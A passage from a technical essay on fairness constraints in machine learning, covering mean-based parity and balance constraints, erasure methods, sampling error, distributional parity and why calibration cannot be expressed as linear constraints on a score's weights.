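Allowing a tolerance also keeps the set of permitted θ convex. The condition −ε ≤ Cθ ≤ ε restricts θ to a slab between two parallel planes, and the line segment between any two points in the slab stays inside it. In the table, allowing a parity gap of 1 instead of removing the original gap of 3 entirely reduces the added error from 3.6 to 1.6, because the added error grows with the square of the gap removed. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same distinction for fairness criteria in general. A lender can search only among models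 that satisfy a criterion exactly, or it can limit some measure of dependence between the score and the group to ε.

Instead of imposing a limit, the bank could add a penalty for the gap to the loss. With the penalty (ρ/2)(Cθ)², the remaining gap in the example is 3/(1 + 2.5ρ), which is 0.86 for ρ = 1 and 0.12 for ρ = 10 and never reaches zero. By contrast, a penalty of ρ|Cθ| closes the gap completely once ρ reaches 1.2, the Lagrange multiplier from the calculation above. The multiplier is the rate at which the loss would fall if the bank relaxed the constraint slightly, so when ρ is higher than that, leaving a gap adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss.

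For a convex loss, every tolerance on the gap has a matching penalty coefficient ρ that gives the same weights. The two still differ in practice, because a regulator can check a limit on the gap without knowing the loss, whereas the gap that results from a given ρ depends on the data and changes when the lender retrains.

### Fair empirical risk minimization

Oneto and Chiappa sort methods for imposing fairness by whether they change the data before fitting, constrain the fitting, or adjust the outputs afterwards. Donini and colleagues' method constrains the fitting, but for linear models it amounts to changing the data beforehand.

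"Empirical Risk Minimization under Fairness Constraints" starts from the standard practice of choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, and adds a limit ε on how much the average loss on positive cases may differ between groups. If the loss counts mistakes, this constraint is not convex, because a small change in the weights can move a person across the threshold and abruptly change the count. The paper therefore replaces the count in the constraint with a linear function of the score, and keeps the usual convex loss in the objective. At ε = 0, the constraint is the perpendicularity condition for the mean form of equal opportunity.

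In the three-feature example this condition is θ₁ = θ₂, so the score is θ₁(x₁ + x₂) + θ₃x₃ + b. The bank can replace the three features with two, x₁ + x₂ and x₃. In both groups, positive cases average 4 on the first and 2 on the second, so any linear model of these two features satisfies the condition, whatever software fits it. Donini and colleagues tested their method with linear and kernel models on five data sets. It improved on the best existing methods on four and was competitive on the fifth.

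The substitution causes a problem if the fitting program penalizes large weights, as many do. The penalty counts θ₁ only once, although the weight applies to two original features, and the result then depends on which feature the bank eliminates. The bank can avoid this by keeping all three features and subtracting from each person's x its component along the difference vector (1, −1, 0). The usual penalty on squared weights then gives the same score as the constrained fit.

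### Randomized classifiers

Lenders need a yes or a no, and acceptance rates are not linear in the weights. Agarwal and colleagues recover linearity by choosing a classifier at random for each applicant. Suppose one classifier's acceptance rate is 10 points higher in group 1 than in group 2, and another's is 5 points lower. A lender that uses the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3 has an expected gap of zero. The expected acceptance rates are averages of the classifiers' rates, weighted by the probability of choosing each classifier, so they are linear in those probabilities even if the classifiers are decision trees or neural networks.

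The constraints take the form Mμ ≤ c, where the vector μ contains conditional moments (averages such as each group's acceptance rate) and the matrix M determines which of them to compare. For parity between two groups, μ holds the rate in group 1, the rate in group 2 and the overall rate, and M has the rows (1, 0, −1), (−1, 0, 1), (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1). The first two rows keep group 1's rate within c of the overall rate, and the other two do the same for group 2.

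The algorithm gives each row a multiplier and alternates between two steps. In the first, it trains a classifier on weighted examples, in which the multipliers lower or raise the penalty for a "yes" to members of each group. In the second, it raises the multipliers of the rows that this classifier violates. The final mixture gives equal probability to the classifiers from all rounds, and its error is close to the lowest that the constraints permit. Only the first step trains a model, so any training method that accepts weighted examples works. The lender needs to know people's groups during training but not when it decides on an application.

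Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression and boosted decision trees on four data sets, including the COMPAS records, that ranged from 7,918 to 60,420 people. In their plots, constraint violation varies much more than error rate, so the method could remove most of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was a Dutch census data set in which the task is to predict whether someone has a prestigious occupation.

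Randomization can give two identical applicants different answers. To avoid this, Agarwal and colleagues also try a grid of multipliers and keep the best single classifier. This is practical for two groups, but with four groups the grid has three dimensions for parity and six for equalized odds, and they found that searching it took too much computation.

*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* extends the algorithm to labels with more than two classes. It repeats the four-row matrix down the diagonal of a larger one. For parity, there is one copy for each class the model can predict, and for equalized odds, one for each pair of predicted and true classes. With two groups and five classes, that makes 20 rows for parity and 100 for equalized odds. On seven multi-class data sets, with logistic regression as the base model, the fairness measures improved by up to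 92 percent. In 90.5 percent of cases, at least one version of the method beat the plain model on fairness or predictive performance and was no worse on the other.

The extended method can also impose parity and equalized odds together. With two classes and different base rates, only a useless classifier satisfies both exactly, so this version has to allow some violation. The tolerance was 0.05 in most of the experiments. On the binary data sets, this version reduced all the fairness measures, though usually each by less than a version that targeted only that criterion. Imposing parity alone on census income data made the gaps in equalized odds larger than with no constraint. In the three-feature example, parity causes a milder form of the same problem by reversing the gap among positives.

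### Transforming an existing score

Sometimes the bank cannot retrain the model, perhaps because it buys the score from another company. It can then use Wei and colleagues' method, which picks the score that meets the constraints while staying as close as possible to the old score in cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimizes. The method treats the old score as an estimate of each person's probability of a positive outcome.

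Write q for a person's old score and s for the new one. The multipliers combine into a single number k for each person, and the new score minimizes

−q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s) + ks.

Setting the derivative to zero and clearing fractions gives ks² − (1 + k)s + q = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is

s = (1 + k − √((1 + k)² − 4kq)) / (2k).

A positive k lowers the score, a negative k raises it, and s approaches q as k approaches zero. For parity between two groups, k is λ/p in group 1 and −λ/(1 − p) in group 2, where p is group 1's share of the population. We therefore only need to search over λ.

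For the imaginary bank with the two-valued score, p is 0.6 and parity requires λ to be about 0.27. In group 1, the scores 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.84 and 0.39. In group 2, they become 0.94 and 0.66. Both groups now have an average score of about 0.73. The original score was calibrated, but the new one isn't, because people in group 1 who now score 0.84 still repay 90 percent of the time.

This version of the formula needs each applicant's group. If the bank may not use the group when it decides, k has to be an average over the groups the applicant might belong to, weighted by their probabilities given x. For balance, k also depends on the label, which is not yet known, so the bank must also estimate the probability of each label. The accuracy of these estimates limits how closely the transformed score satisfies the constraints.

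### Erasing the difference from the data

A constraint on θ covers one score. A hospital that shares embeddings needs every linear score that anyone fits to obey it, and so has to edit the features instead. *LEACE* proves that the following conditions are equivalent, so that if one holds, they all do:

- Every group has the same average features.
- Every feature has zero covariance with every group indicator.
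- No linear model predicts the group with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss one uses.
- Every linear score satisfies statistical parity with respect to the group.

By statistical parity the paper means equal average output in every group, not equal acceptance rates.

The derivation of C already links the first, second and fourth conditions, but the third needs a separate argument. Under a convex loss, replacing every prediction in a group by the group's average prediction cannot raise the expected loss. If all groups have the same average features, these average predictions are the same for every group, so a constant prediction does at least as well as the linear model. Conversely, if zero weights are optimal for cross-entropy, the derivative of the expected loss must be zero at those weights. Writing out the derivative shows that this happens only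 if the groups' average features are equal.

To write out the *LEACE* edit for two groups, let d be the difference between their average features, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the features. The edited features are

x′ = x − d (dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d).

Each person's features x move along the direction d by an amount that depends only on x. The hospital needs group labels to compute d, but it can then edit the features of people whose group it does not know.

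This edit is closely related to constrained least squares. Applying the unconstrained weights θ̂ to x′ gives, apart from a constant, a linear score in the original features with weights

θ̂ − Σ⁻¹d(dᵀΣ⁻¹d)⁻¹dᵀθ̂.

This is the constrained solution with dᵀ in place of C, because H is Σ times the number of people, which cancels. A bank that fits its own score by least squares therefore gets the same score whether it edits the data or constrains the weights. Erasure has the advantage of also applying to scores that other people fit later.

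*LEACE* tests a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography, using features computed by the language model BERT. Erasing gender from the features lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 percent and reduced the gap in true positive rates between women and men, combined over all professions, from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the classifier to the edited features raised accuracy to 78.1 percent and the gap to 0.158. The theorem allows this because the true positive rate compares people in the same profession, while the edit equalizes averages only over all professions together.

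### Erasing within each class

Marginal erasure, the edit above, corresponds to parity, and erasure within each class corresponds to balance. He et al. construct the within-class edit by applying the LEACE formula to two difference vectors, one for each class, so it removes up to two directions from the data instead of one. The hospital needs both labels to fit the edit but doesn't need either to apply it, because every patient's features go through the same formula.

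Their main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The label was whether the patient had a collapsed lung, and the group was whether the patient had a chest tube. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so the two groups have very different base rates. About 88 percent of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without. For each of three image models, the researchers fitted the edits on one set of patients, trained classifiers to detect tubes on a second set, and tested everything on a third.

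The results below are for the main image model. Each number is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tube classifiers also received the diagnosis, and the table shows how well they ranked patients with the same diagnosis.

| Task | Original features | Marginal erasure | Within-class erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
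| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube given diagnosis, linear model | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube given diagnosis, better of linear model and neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Marginal erasure lowered the linear diagnosis model's performance by 0.176, and within-class erasure lowered it by 0.042. The parity requirement accounts for most of the difference. Suppose sick patients score D points higher than healthy ones, whether or not they have a tube. If patients with and without a tube must have the same average score, those with a tube must score 0.77D lower within each class, where 0.77 is the difference in base rates between the two groups. A sick patient with a tube then scores only 0.23D above a healthy patient without one. In the experiment, marginal erasure made collapsed lungs harder to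 detect in patients with a tube than in those without. Comparisons between patients with a tube and patients without one accounted for 73 percent of the drop in performance.

In the bottom row of the table, tube detection stays well above chance after either edit, because erasure removes only differences in averages and neural networks can use other differences.

He and colleagues also ran the comparison with four image models on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, such as smiling and high cheekbones. Most of these pairs are weakly associated. Among the third of pairs with the strongest association, within-class erasure reduced the loss from comparisons across groups by about two thirds. Among the weakest third, it did very slightly worse than marginal erasure, which removes fewer directions. Over all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction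 for multiple tests. A hospital therefore has good reason to prefer within-class erasure when base rates differ greatly, but little to gain from it otherwise.

### Sampling error in the constraints

All these methods compute average features from a sample, and the population's averages are slightly different. Suppose that the score has a standard deviation of 2 within each cell, and that the training data contain 50 positives from group 1 and 200 from group 2. The difference between their average scores then has a standard error of

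√(2²/50 + 2²/200) = √0.1 ≈ 0.32.

If the bank makes this difference exactly zero in the training data, the gap in the population will typically be around 0.3 in either direction, and about one time in twenty it will exceed 0.62. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small cell. Doubling the large cell to 400 people only reduces the standard error to 0.30, while doubling the small one to 100 reduces it to about 0.24.

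Agarwal and colleagues prove a general version of this for their algorithm. For most common types of model, the violation of a parity constraint in the population shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size. For equalized odds, the cell's size matters instead, so halving the violation takes four times as many people in the smallest cell. Their analysis sets the tolerance for each constraint by the same rule, with looser limits for smaller groups, because enforcing a very tight limit on a small cell mostly fits noise.

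The calculation with 50 and 200 people holds the weights fixed. Fitting a new score to erased data can do more harm, because the new weights can pick up whatever difference the edit missed. The edit removes the estimated difference vector, which points in a slightly wrong direction, and the error has a component along every feature. He and colleagues estimate the length of the remaining difference, in units of the features' standard deviation, as roughly the square root of (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)), where d is the number of features, n the number of people and p the share of one group.

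The X-ray data had 768 features, and among patients without a collapsed lung, only about 100 of the images used to fit the edit showed a tube. With these numbers, the formula gives a remaining difference of about 2.8 standard deviations. This is a rough upper limit on the danger, because an attacker also has to find the right direction from limited data.

Their results show the effect. Among patients without a collapsed lung, a linear model detected tubes with a score of 0.651 after within-class erasure, compared with 0.608 after the marginal version. Within-class erasure is supposed to prevent this detection. When the researchers fitted the edit on the same images they released, its score fell to 0.502, which is chance. The score for the marginal version was still 0.564, so sampling error did not explain all of that version's remaining leak.

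To learn its actual gap, a bank has to measure it on people whose records it did not use for fitting. If those cells also contain 50 and 200 people, the measurement has a standard error of 0.32, and the bank cannot distinguish a true gap of 0.3 from zero.

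## What equal average scores leave uncontrolled

A score with the same distribution in two groups also has the same average in both, so a score that fails a mean constraint fails the full criterion too. But equal averages don't guarantee equal distributions. Suppose half of group 1 scores 0.4 and the other half 0.6, while half of group 2 scores 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, but a threshold of 0.7 selects nobody from group 1 and half of group 2. A threshold of 0.3 selects everyone in group 1 but only half of group 2.

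It is no accident that these two gaps point in opposite directions. For any score between 0 and 1, the average is the share of people above a threshold t, averaged over all thresholds:

E[S] = ∫₀¹ P(S > t) dt.

Equal averages therefore mean that the gaps in selection rates cancel out over the whole range of thresholds. In the example, group 1's rate is 50 points higher for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4 and 50 points lower for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. But if the bank uses only one threshold, the gap there can be almost 100 points. If everyone in group 1 scores 0.50, while 98 percent of group 2 scores 0.49 and the rest 0.99, the averages are equal, but a threshold of 0.495 selects all of group 1 and 2 percent of group 2.

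Balance has the same weakness within each class. The balanced score in the three-feature example gives positives an average of 6 in both groups, but balance doesn't control how widely their scores spread around 6. Suppose the scores follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, with a standard deviation of 1 in group 1 and 3 in group 2.

| Threshold | Positives selected, group 1 | Positives selected, group 2 |
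|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 63% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 16% | 37% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 16% |

A lender that accepts only the very best scores would accept over a hundred times as large a share of group 2's repayers as of group 1's.

The bank cannot fix this by adding a few more rows to C. If the features in a cell have covariance matrix Σ, the score's variance there is θᵀΣθ, so equal variances require θᵀ(Σ₁ − Σ₂)θ = 0, which is quadratic in the weights. With two features and Σ₁ − Σ₂ = diag(1, −1), the equation becomes θ₁² = θ₂². The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) both satisfy it, but their midpoint (1, 0) does not.

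### Thresholds and curves

If the bank doubles every score and adds 10, equal averages stay equal. A curved transformation, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), usually makes them unequal.

Suppose a single feature x equals 2 for everyone in group 1, and equals 0 for half of group 2 and 4 for the other half. The feature averages 2 in both groups, so any score θx + b has the same average in both. With θ = 1 and b = 0, everyone in group 1 has log-odds of 2, or a probability of 0.88. The two halves of group 2 have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.98, which average 0.74.

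If we require equal average probabilities instead of equal average scores, the constraint is no longer linear in the weights. In this example, it holds only if θ = 0 or b = −2θ. The pairs (θ, b) = (0, 2) and (1, −2) are both solutions, but their midpoint (0.5, 0) is not, because it gives average probabilities of 0.73 and 0.69.

A threshold is a more extreme curve, a step from 0 to 1. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes how Donini and colleagues and Zafar and colleagues in effect replace the step with the score itself. A person 10 points above the threshold then counts ten times as much as a person 1 point above it, although both get the same loan.

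Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, point out that limiting the covariance between score and group places no useful limit on the gap in selection rates. They replace the step function that turns scores into decisions with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. If everyone's value on the curve lies within γ of 0 or 1, and γ is small, a small gap in average values guarantees a small gap in selection rates. According to their theorem, the gap in selection rates exceeds the gap in average values by at most γ, but the excess can reach 2γ. If everyone in group 1 has a value of 0.6 and everyone in group 2 a value of 0.4, then γ is 0.4 and the gap in average values is 0.2. The lender accepts all of group 1 and none of group 2, so the gap in selection rates is 1, which exceeds 0.2 by 2γ.

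The guarantee is therefore useful only if the curve is steep. Khatti and colleagues tested this on census incomes and law-school records, with a required ratio between the groups' selection rates, as in the 80 percent rule. With an ordinary sigmoid, the actual ratio fell far short of the required one. With a sigmoid 50 times as steep, the two nearly matched. They could also raise the ratio by limiting the covariance, but they had no simple way to tell which limit would produce a given ratio.

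Steep curves make the optimization problem nonconvex, and exact constraints on selection rates can fail on new data. In the experiments in *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024), these exact constraints tended to produce models that scored many people very close to the threshold. Slight changes in the data then flip many decisions, and the parity achieved in training disappears.

### Randomized decisions

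The probability of a yes determines the whole distribution of a yes-or-no decision, and it is also the decision's mean. So if the bank accepts each applicant with probability S, the acceptance rate in a cell equals the average score there. Balance of the score is then the same condition as equalized odds of the decisions, and mean parity of the score is the same as full parity of the decisions. In the first example, the bank would accept half of each group.

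This also keeps the constraints linear in the weights, as long as every score lies between 0 and 1. The bank can require 0 ≤ θ·x + b ≤ 1 for each applicant, which adds two linear inequalities per person and leaves the problem convex. If it instead clips scores to this range, it adds another nonlinearity, and the equality may no longer hold.

Few lenders would want to do this. *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* (2019) objects that random decisions seem capricious and that a rejected applicant can apply again. Repeat applications also undo the parity. An applicant with score S who may apply twice succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − S)², and the average of this probability depends on the spread of the scores as well as their mean. In the first example, the scores of 0.4 and 0.6 in group 1 give probabilities of 0.64 and 0.84, or 74 percent overall. The scores of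 0.1 and 0.9 in group 2 give 0.19 and 0.99, or 59 percent overall.

### When equal averages are enough

For scores that take more than two values, equal averages suffice if the distributions can differ only in their average. The standard example is a normal score with the same variance in every cell. Two normal distributions with the same mean and variance are identical, so balance gives full separation, and any single threshold gives equalized odds. This holds for every linear score if the features are jointly normal with the same covariance matrix in every cell, which is the assumption behind linear discriminant analysis.

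Even under this assumption, equal overall averages don't give full parity. Each group is a mixture of positives and negatives, and when base rates differ, the mixtures have different shapes. The weights (1, 0, 3) in the three-feature example give both groups an average of 6.5. Group 1 is half positives around 9 and half negatives around 4, while group 2 is one quarter positives around 8 and three quarters negatives around 6. If the standard deviation is 1 in every cell, a threshold of 8 selects 42 percent of group 1 and 14 percent of group 2.

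Under these normal distributions, two groups with different base rates can have identical mixtures in only two cases, neither of them useful to a bank. Either positives and negatives have the same average score, or the base rates add up to 1 and the score ranks positives above negatives in one group and below them in the other.

### Weak and strong parity

Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, call equal average predictions weak demographic parity and identical distributions strong demographic parity. They measure the distance from strong parity by how far the predictions would have to move, in mean squared distance, for all groups to share one distribution. For normal predictions this distance has two parts:

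unfairness = (variance of the group averages) + (variance of the group standard deviations).

The first part is the variance of the group means, and the second is the variance of the group standard deviations, with each group weighted by its size. Weak parity makes the first part zero and leaves the second unchanged. If two equally large groups both average 6, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the first part is 0 and the second is 1.

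In this setting, the most accurate prediction with strong parity takes the original score, subtracts the group's average, divides by the group's standard deviation, multiplies by the average standard deviation, and adds the overall average. In the example, a score of 7 in group 1 and a score of 9 in group 2 both become 8, because each lies one standard deviation above its group's average. Averaging the old and new predictions leaves a quarter of the unfairness, because the measure is quadratic.

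The repaired model applies different weights to different groups, so the lender must know each applicant's group to compute the score. Under a constraint like Cθ = 0, the lender can compute the score without that information.

Tierny and colleagues compared methods on three data sets: violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, law students' grades, and blood pressure in over 130,000 intensive-care patients. An earlier method by Fukuchi and Sakuma, one of those compared, equalizes the averages but assumes that features have the same spread in every group. The table gives the largest gap between groups, at any threshold, in the share of people below it.

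| Method | Crime rates | Law-school grades | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear model | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Equal averages, assuming equal spread | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Equal averages and standard deviations | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

On the blood pressure data, equalizing averages barely reduced the gap, while equalizing the spread as well removed most of it. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier method fits separate weights for each group and its results varied a lot between runs. The full correction reduced accuracy on the crime data, where the share of within-group variance that the model explained fell from 0.46 to 0.38, but the loss was negligible on the other two data sets.

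### Equal class averages on the Dutch census

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of balance against separation in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, though their main subject is whether a model's internal features should carry any information about a person's group. They used five tabular data sets (US census incomes, the Dutch census, crime in US communities, Taiwanese credit card defaults, and COMPAS) and two chest X-ray tasks, detecting edema and detecting an enlarged heart. To widen the differences in base rates, they removed half of the positive cases from the group with the lower rate.

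They compared ordinary training with two kinds of alignment, one that gives the features the same distribution in each group and one that does this separately within each class. The within-class version reduced the equalized-odds gap on six of the seven tasks, for example from 0.28 to 0.08 on the US census and from 0.15 to 0.04 on COMPAS. The exception was the crime data, where one group had fewer than 80 test cases in a class. Aligning whole groups reduced the gap in selection rates to 0.05 or less on every task but increased the equalized-odds gap on four of the five tabular data sets.

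In a further experiment on the Dutch census, Parikh and colleagues asked whether equal class averages would be enough for separation. The task is again to predict who has a high-level occupation, and the groups are women and men, with base rates of 0.20 and 0.62 after the removal. The researchers retrained the last part of the model with an added penalty,

λ Σ_y (E[S | Y = y, women] − E[S | Y = y, men])²,

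which is zero exactly when both balance conditions hold. They tried λ = 1, 10 and 100, and larger values as a check.

Without the penalty, average scores differed between groups by 0.041 among negatives and by −0.028 among positives. With λ at 100 or more, both differences were 0.000 on both the training and test data. But the equalized-odds gap was 0.06 to 0.08, up from 0.055 without the penalty. The calibration gap, which compares how far each group's average score lies from its outcome rate, rose from 0.22 to 0.41.

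| Method | Ranking accuracy | Selection-rate gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.896 | 0.296 | 0.055 | 0.22 |
| Equal class averages (λ = 100) | 0.883 | 0.266 | 0.081 | 0.41 |
| Same score distribution within each class | 0.881 | 0.257 | 0.024 | 0.24 |
| Same score distribution in each group | 0.813 | 0.006 | 0.258 | 0.44 |

Ranking accuracy is measured as in the chest X-ray results, where 0.5 is chance. Parikh and colleagues attribute the result to the shapes of the score distributions, which can still differ under the penalty. The third row supports this explanation, because matching the whole distribution within each class cut the equalized-odds gap by more than half.

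The rise in the calibration gap probably has a more specific cause. A score that gave everyone nearly the same value would have a calibration gap close to the difference in base rates, 0.62 − 0.20 = 0.42. The researchers also measured calibration by comparing the log-odds corrections that the groups need. These would differ by 1.88 for a nearly constant score, and they differed by 1.87 for the penalized model. So the penalty seems to have closed the gaps partly by squeezing all the scores together. This barely affects ranking accuracy, which depends only on the order of the scores.

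The way they computed the penalty may explain the squeezing. They estimated it on small random batches of people, and a batch shows chance differences in average score even if the true difference is zero. The squares of these chance differences shrink only if the scores have less spread, so a large λ favors compressed scores. An exact constraint Cθ = 0 has no such effect, because any multiple of a solution is also a solution and the loss alone determines the scale. The third row of the table also has equal class averages, and its calibration gap is only 0.24. Balance does conflict with calibration when base rates differ, but the calibration gap here need not be as large as 0.41.

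The experiment is better evidence on separation, although the ordinary model had little disparity to remove. A data set with a larger initial equalized-odds gap, such as the US census, would have been a harder test.

### Constraints on more of the distribution

Matching entire score distributions satisfies the chosen criterion at every threshold, but it reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on the criterion. Under full parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates, a bound that Parikh and colleagues take from earlier work. On the altered Dutch data the bound is 0.42, so at least one group has an error rate of 21 percent or more, however good the features are. When Parikh and colleagues aligned whole groups, ranking accuracy fell by 0.07 to 0.19 on the tabular data sets.

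Within-class alignment usually lowered performance by at most 0.03, but it can hide real differences between groups. If the sick patients in one group are more severely ill than those in the other, a model with full separation must still give both sets of sick patients the same distribution of scores. The same score then corresponds to different severities in the two groups. Balance has a milder form of this problem, since it removes only the difference in average scores.

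Most lenders need parity only at the thresholds they might use. In *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020) give the example of a bank that wants few defaults and will set a high threshold, but doesn't yet know which. They first consider constraints on the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. One such constraint requires repayers in both groups to have the same probability of outscoring a random defaulter. Like an average score, the area reduces a whole distribution to one number. In their example the constraint holds, yet at a threshold of 0.85 the bank rejects 30 percent of one group's repayers and 60 percent of the other's. The rates are equal only at a threshold of 0.72, where about a quarter of defaulters would also get loans.

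They instead compare the groups' distributions at a few chosen points. If the distributions nearly match at these points and have no very flat or steep stretches, they also nearly match in between, with an error that shrinks as the points get closer together. In tests on COMPAS and US census income data, constraints at two points, one eighth and one quarter, aligned the groups' distributions throughout the top quarter of the range. Ranking accuracy fell slightly on COMPAS and more noticeably on the census data. The constraints involve counts of people above a threshold, so fitting again requires smooth approximations, and the problem is no longer convex.

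Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, apply the same idea to predictions of continuous quantities such as pay. They observe that rules on pay gaps usually require medians and quartiles, and that lending audits compare approval rates at the cutoffs lenders use. Their method adjusts existing predictions so that a fixed share of each group's predictions falls below each chosen threshold.

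With one threshold z, the method adds a penalty λ for a final prediction at or below z, and a penalty p(y − f)² for moving a person's prediction from f to y, where p is the group's share of the population. If λ is positive, the method minimizes the total penalty by raising every prediction less than √(λ/p) below z to just above z and leaving the rest unchanged. If λ is negative, it lowers predictions in the same way. Only predictions near the threshold change, which preserves accuracy elsewhere. But the method also bunches people just above or just below the threshold, and two applicants with almost the same original prediction can end up on opposite sides of it.

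The bank can set the fees without knowing anyone's outcome, because the constraint involves only predictions and groups. But it needs to know each person's group when it makes the prediction, as it does when correcting averages and standard deviations.

### What mean constraints offer

Mean constraints keep the fitting problem convex for a linear score, and they rely on averages, which are easier to estimate than selection rates. In group 1 of the first example, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, so a sample of 100 people gives an average with a standard error of 0.01. The same sample gives the share of the group above 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05. A score between 0 and 1 never has a larger variance than a yes-or-no decision with the same average.

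An auditor can check a mean constraint without individual records. The average score in a cell is θ·μ + b, so the weights and the cell's average features are enough. If the averages differ, the auditor can rule out full parity or separation without looking at any threshold, but if they agree, the auditor still has to compare selection rates at the lender's cutoff.

Balance also continues to hold when base rates change, provided that the people within each cell stay the same on average. Suppose group 2's base rate in the three-feature example rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The balance rows don't change, because they compare cells, but the parity row becomes (1, −0.5, −0.5). The parity weights (0.2, 1, 0.6) now leave a gap of 0.6 between the groups. Parikh and colleagues prove the corresponding result for whole distributions. When they trained on data with equal base rates and tested on data with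 increasingly unequal base rates, whole-group alignment lost parity, and its selection-rate gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. The equalized-odds gap under within-class alignment stayed between 0.03 and 0.05.

Equal average scores leave the spread of scores uncontrolled, and how much that matters depends on how the score is used. If an insurer charges each customer in proportion to a risk score, equal average scores mean equal average premiums. If a lender uses a fixed cutoff, selection rates may still differ between groups. The lender can fit the score under mean constraints, then measure the selection rates at that cutoff on new applicants. If they differ too much, it can add a constraint at the cutoff, although this makes the fitting problem harder.

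## Why no set of linear equations expresses calibration

Parity and balance average over fixed sets of people, but calibration averages over people who share a score, and those sets change with the weights. Suppose a score is θ₁ × income + θ₂ × years as a customer. One applicant has an income of 4 and 2 years as a customer, and another has an income of 2 and 4 years. With weights of 0.1 and 0.1, both score 0.6, so calibration averages their outcomes together. With weights of 0.1 and 0.05, they score 0.5 and 0.4, so calibration averages their outcomes in separate groups.

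For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues exclude both calibration and predictive parity from their method. Predictive parity requires accepted applicants to repay at the same rate in every group. But a nonlinear equation can have a linear equivalent. For example, (θ₁ − θ₂)² = 0 has the same solutions as the linear equation θ₁ = θ₂. To show that calibration has no linear equivalent, we have to look at the set of calibrated scores itself.

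Outside some degenerate cases, no list of linear equations or inequalities in the weights, with coefficients fixed in advance, has exactly the calibrated scores as its solutions. The midpoint of two solutions to a linear equation is also a solution, and the same is true of linear inequalities, since the average of two numbers that are at most c is also at most c. To prove the claim, it is therefore enough to find two calibrated scores whose midpoint is not calibrated.

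Calibration does become linear if the scores are fixed and the outcome rates are the unknowns. If two equally common types of applicant both score 0.3, and nobody else does, their repayment rates q₁ and q₂ must satisfy q₁ + q₂ = 0.6. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) writes many notions of calibration as linear constraints on outcome probabilities in this way. A bank, however, chooses the scores and must take the repayment rates as given.

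### Three types of applicant

Suppose a group consists of three equally common types of people, who repay at rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. People of the same type have the same features, so they get the same score. If each type has its own indicator feature and b is zero, the three weights are the three scores, so every possible score is linear.

If all three types have different scores, calibration requires each type's score to equal its repayment rate. If types share a score, it must equal their average rate. This leaves five calibrated scores.

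| Types that share a score | Type 1 (repays 20%) | Type 2 (repays 40%) | Type 3 (repays 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The midpoint of the calibrated scores (0.2, 0.4, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is (0.35, 0.45, 0.7). The midpoint gives each type a different score, so calibration would require each score to equal that type's repayment rate. The scores differ from those rates by 0.15, 0.05 and 0.2, or 0.13 on average, so the midpoint is not calibrated. But it satisfies every linear equation that both calibrated scores satisfy, so no set of linear equations can hold for exactly the calibrated scores.

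In this example, the only linear equation that all five calibrated scores satisfy, apart from its multiples, is S₁ + S₂ + S₃ = 1.5, which is mean calibration. The five scores are the corners of a pentagon in the plane this equation describes. A linear inequality that holds at all five corners also holds throughout the pentagon, so even the tightest inequalities that allow these scores also allow the rest of the pentagon, where no score is calibrated.

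The argument works for any finite number of types. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, observe that each calibrated score comes from dividing the types into sets and giving everyone in a set that set's outcome rate. The types can be divided in only finitely many ways, so there are finitely many calibrated scores. When two scores satisfy a set of linear conditions, every score between them does too, so linear conditions can't describe a finite collection of two or more scores. This remains true if the linear score represents log-odds instead of a probability, because changing the scale doesn't change the number of calibrated scores.

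The number of divisions grows from 5 for three types to 115,975 for ten. Different divisions occasionally give the same score. With rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, for example, everyone gets 0.5 whether the bank pools all three types or only the first and third. If the score can depend on the group, the bank divides the types in each group separately, so two groups with three types each can have 5 × 5 = 25 calibrated scores.

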